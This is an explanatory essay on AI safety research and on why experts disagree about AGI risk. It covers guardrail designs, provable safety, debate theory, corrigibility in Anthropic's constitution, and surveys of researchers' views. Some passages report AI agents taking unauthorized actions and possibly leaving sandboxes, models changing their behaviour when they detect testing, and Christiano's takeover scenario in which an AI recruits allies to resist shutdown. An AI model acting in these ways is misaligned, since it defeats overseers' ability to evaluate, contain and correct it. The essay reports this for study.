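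As Dung and Mai describe it, the design has two parts. One forms theories about how the world works, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and say how uncertain the answers are. The system is still a neural network, but developers would train it from scratch to estimate probabilities instead of training it to imitate people and then rewarding it for good answers. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over its theories:

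P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose the data make one theory 90% likely, and under that theory an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A rival theory is 10% likely, and under it the chance is 30%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309, or about 3%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, but a system that used only the most likely theory would allow it.

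The calculation helps only if the network gives good probabilities and considers the right theories, and developers would have to check both by experiment. Someone must also define what counts as harm. Anyone could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Dung and Mai list lost performance as one of the general reasons safety methods fail, since developers may not adopt a safe system that does less than its rivals. This is a serious problem for Scientist AI when companies are competing to sell agents, but less so for the guardrail, which a company could add to an agent it already has.

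Other researchers have returned to MIRI's early hope of proving that an AI is safe. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others described a family of "guaranteed safe" designs with three parts. A world model describes the possible effects of an action mathematically, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI's actions will satisfy the specification, or at least a limit on the probability that they won't. ARIA, a British government research agency, backed a £59 million programme on these lines, led by Dalrymple.

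Supporters of these designs agree with the philosophy-first camp that tests alone cannot give enough confidence. They do not usually hope to prove that a large language model is safe, because such networks are complicated statistical models of often chaotic processes, including human behaviour. A narrower proof looks more practical. For example, if an AI proposes settings for an electricity grid, a verifier might prove that the settings will not overload any line, without knowing how the AI chose them.

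AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks, so producing the proof may become easier than modelling the system and defining safety, which both remain hard. A proof about a grid is only as good as the model of the grid, as Goertzel pointed out about safety proofs in general. Dung and Mai argue that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow and allow a catastrophe nobody thought to exclude. Engineers can measure a grid and write down its limits, but nobody has a comparable model of a whole society or a complete list of what must not happen to it.

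### A theory of learning from debate

Recent work on debate shows how mathematics can correct an idea that was conceived with experiments in mind. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two AIs to argue for opposite answers before a human judge. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can point to the faulty step, and the judge checks only that step instead of solving the whole problem.

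In theory, a judge who can solve only fairly easy problems could, with perfect debaters, reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the result shows only that a winning strategy exists for the debater with the correct answer, not that training will find it. Landgrebe and Smith noticed the same gap between the existence of a suitable network and finding it.

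*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap. Lechner and colleagues also expect AI's main advantage over people to come from having learned things about the world that people have not, rather than from raw computation. In their model, each round begins with a new question that has two possible answers. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters do not know at the start how the judge decides, and nobody ever tells them the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the debaters propose before they learn.

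For some problems, debaters who compete cannot learn at all, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts will teach them most, instead of those most likely to win. Earlier work had assumed that debate was useful because the debaters competed. Lechner and colleagues also defined a number, the debate learning dimension, that gives the fewest mistakes cooperating debaters can guarantee if they follow a fixed strategy and the judge never errs.

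Their result about judges who do err is more worrying. They proved that for any fixed d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best possible learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least a constant times d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong in k rounds. If d is 20 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 rounds (1%), the debaters would give about 2,000 wrong answers (20%), leaving the constant aside. In ordinary learning, where the teacher reveals the correct answer after each question, a learner in a comparable position can bring its error rate down towards the teacher's 1%.

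These are worst cases, and the paper does not claim that debates between language models resemble them. But human judges do make mistakes, and Google DeepMind's plan relies partly on methods of this kind. The theory gives researchers a specific experiment to run on current models, in which they deliberately corrupt a small share of the verdicts and measure how fast the debaters' errors grow. They might not have thought to look for such a large effect without the mathematics.

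### Philosophers at AI companies

A growing number of AI companies were hiring philosophers by July 2026, according to *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

The best-known example is Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on the character of its Claude models. She was the main author of the long constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the risk from power-seeking AI, joined Anthropic in late 2025 and contributed to the constitution. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains reasons, which Anthropic hopes Claude will apply sensibly to unforeseen cases. Anthropic uses the text in training and studies how the resulting models respond to difficult requests.

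Some of the questions come from the older theoretical work. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it disagrees with a decision, though it may object openly. This addresses the corrigibility problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda. MIRI's researchers looked for a mathematical goal that would make an agent neither resist its off switch nor try to get someone to press it, but reported that none of their proposals fully worked. Anthropic instead explains the idea in English and trains a model to act on it. This is much easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will last in a more capable model.

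At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Iason Gabriel has worked for years on whose values an AI should follow. In a 2020 paper he argued that developers should look for fair principles that people could accept despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it in. This is close to the question of how an AI should serve several people, which both *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's agenda had left out.

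Few of these jobs are philosophy-first in the sense of settling questions about AGI before testing anything. Askell and her colleagues work on models that already exist, so they can revise a passage and see whether a model behaves differently. Their method is closer to Goertzel's plan to study an early system's ethics by experiment than to MIRI's plan to work out the theory first. But they still need argument to decide what to aim for, because measuring how often Claude accepts correction does not settle whether it should do so when Claude is right and the people correcting it are wrong.

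## Who takes which side, and why they still disagree

People who agree about how to study AGI often disagree about how dangerous it is. The table sorts some of the main participants by method and by whether they worry that people will lose control of AI.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Relies mainly on experiments** | Pachocki | LeCun; Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of Mechanize |
| **Relies mainly on argument** | Yudkowsky | Deutsch; Landgrebe and Smith |

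The sorting is rough, because everyone in the table uses some of both methods.

The theorists differ mostly about whether such a machine is coming. In 2025 MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can ever build AGI, so they see no risk of losing control of it. Deutsch thinks people can build an AGI, but only after a philosophical breakthrough, and he expects it to be a person. In his 2019 essay he denied that faster hardware would make AGIs uniquely dangerous, arguing that people would use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

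The experimentalists disagree about what recent evidence means. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things nobody had authorized. Pachocki discusses one that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not try to manipulate people, but they took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in different settings. Pachocki sees this as a failure to generalize. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blames leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. Both may be right, since an agent that generalized badly could try to get out and then succeed because the sandbox leaked. But if LeCun has found the main cause, better containment should largely solve the problem.

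LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul that October, he said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule people. He added that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*). That is a large exception, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. Pachocki expects AI systems to do a growing share of the work of improving AI.

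### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano belongs in both rows of the table because he has worked on training models from human preferences and, at the Alignment Research Center, on theory. He also led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026.

In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

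Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. The superforecasters of 2023 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%, but they were judging a somewhat different outcome and made their estimates before three years of rapid progress.

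Some of Christiano's reasons come from observation. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said AI systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Others concern machines that nobody has built. He argued that a capable AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble.

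He thinks no current approach to alignment gives people better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will solve the problem while they are rapidly improving. The percentages are personal judgements, and other researchers with the same information give very different ones. But his career makes it hard to attribute his worry to inexperience with either method.

### Studies of the disagreement

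In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. Each then read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage was Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and another was an ordinary magazine article that served as a control.

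Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that users can control, and the other saw future AI as an agent that they may not be able to control. Overall, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. But 77%, including many who doubted the more alarming claims, thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

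Field compares the clusters to Steinhardt's Engineering and Philosophy approaches but says the two divisions are distinct. The survey had no question about which method people trusted. Safety researchers, the most worried group, were more confident than academics that existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI, with average ratings of 3.57 and 2.40 out of 5.

Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it less well were more likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry may also lead people to read about safety, which would produce the same correlation.

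The passages hardly changed anyone's mind, which is some evidence against the idea that reading more would convince sceptics. But the test was weak because the passages were short and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. The sample also included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. The response rate was about 10%, so the percentages may not represent the field.

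In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead studied what people say in public, analysing 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technologists. They used three language models to break each guest's argument into premises, fill in those left unstated, and label each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

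The guests' arguments led to 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled other points.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
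| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. One of the pairs was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether new abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about the same things.

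Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the results depend on language models sorting the premises correctly. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts talked for months. It reached the same diagnosis, and the experts still disagreed almost as much at the end. If the diagnosis is right, the dispute may persist mainly because nobody can yet check the forecasts that divide the two sides.

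In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that four activities have joined several overlapping groups into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. These activities are web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Many members share an interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and in longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. A student might join a university group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and later work on language models at a technology company.

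This helps explain how the worried side recruits people and keeps its ideas in circulation, though a close community can still be right. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, so their study cannot show whether sceptics form their views differently.

### Training and standards of evidence

One explanation for the dispute is that people learn in their training what counts as good evidence. Some direct support comes from Vael Gates's interviews with about 100 AI experts in 2022. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers prefer safety material that is technical, less philosophical and written by people in their own field.

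The two sides also publish in different places. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that many safety researchers post their work on the forum LessWrong instead of sending it to journals or conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has written that some claims on the forum lead established academics to dismiss its members as confident people who know very little.

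The contrast is smaller than it looks, because machine-learning researchers of all kinds now release papers before formal review. Training also doesn't predict who is worried. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could endanger humanity, while LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction. Professional standards probably affect which arguments people are willing to read, but they cannot be the main reason some people are more worried than others.

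### The claim that only builders know

The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan gives a blunt version of a second explanation. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he says that many of the worried young people at AI companies "aren't really engineers", come from philosophy or the humanities, and have never worked at large companies that build real products with discipline. Amodei made the same point more mildly about people who do not build AI systems every day.

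Field's survey offers a little support. Safety researchers knew slightly less about machine-learning concepts than other respondents, and people in industry were the most likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. But they also have more to gain from continued development, and the survey cannot separate the two influences.

Jordan's description does not fit Pachocki, Hinton or Christiano, who have all built important systems or methods and still worry. Experience of building is therefore not enough to remove the worry. Builders also lack feedback on their forecasts about AGI, the problem that the 2014 study of AI predictions identified. They learn within months whether a training method works, but they have never been able to test whether they can control a machine more capable than themselves. Their experience is therefore better evidence about the next model than about a superintelligence.

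Jordan also suggests that people who resign over safety enjoy the attention and feel virtuous. This is conjecture about their motives, and it would not weaken their arguments even if it were true.

### Commercial interest

Critics of the companies suspect that they favour learning by building because it lets them keep building. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people took on. The article also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These accounts are direct evidence that OpenAI filtered what the public saw, but they come from anonymous former staff and cover only one company.

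Stewart has compared AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, but tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of AI companies often warn about theirs. Transformer argues that these warnings also serve the companies by presenting them as the responsible developers who must build powerful AI before someone worse does. That may be true of some executives, but if a company's interest can explain both reassurance and alarm, it does not predict which its staff will express.

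Some people close to the companies also argue for measures that would cost those companies money. Christiano wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He has said "I think they should stop that right now", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Pachocki has also called for slowdowns.

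Competition seems to affect what companies do more clearly than what their researchers believe. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day Pachocki published his essay, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he is not saying that researchers as a whole should greatly accelerate this research.

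The worried side has financial interests too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of advanced AI. Many safety organizations depend on donors who believe the risk is serious, so a researcher who concluded that it was small might lose funding. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported this figure.

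The idea that money changes what either side believes is still conjecture. People who think building AGI is too dangerous are unlikely to found AI companies, and people who think the risk is negligible rarely apply to work at MIRI. This sorting would produce the present pattern even if salaries had never influenced anyone's opinion. To separate the two effects, someone would have to survey researchers before they join a company or a safety organization and again several years later, including those who have left.
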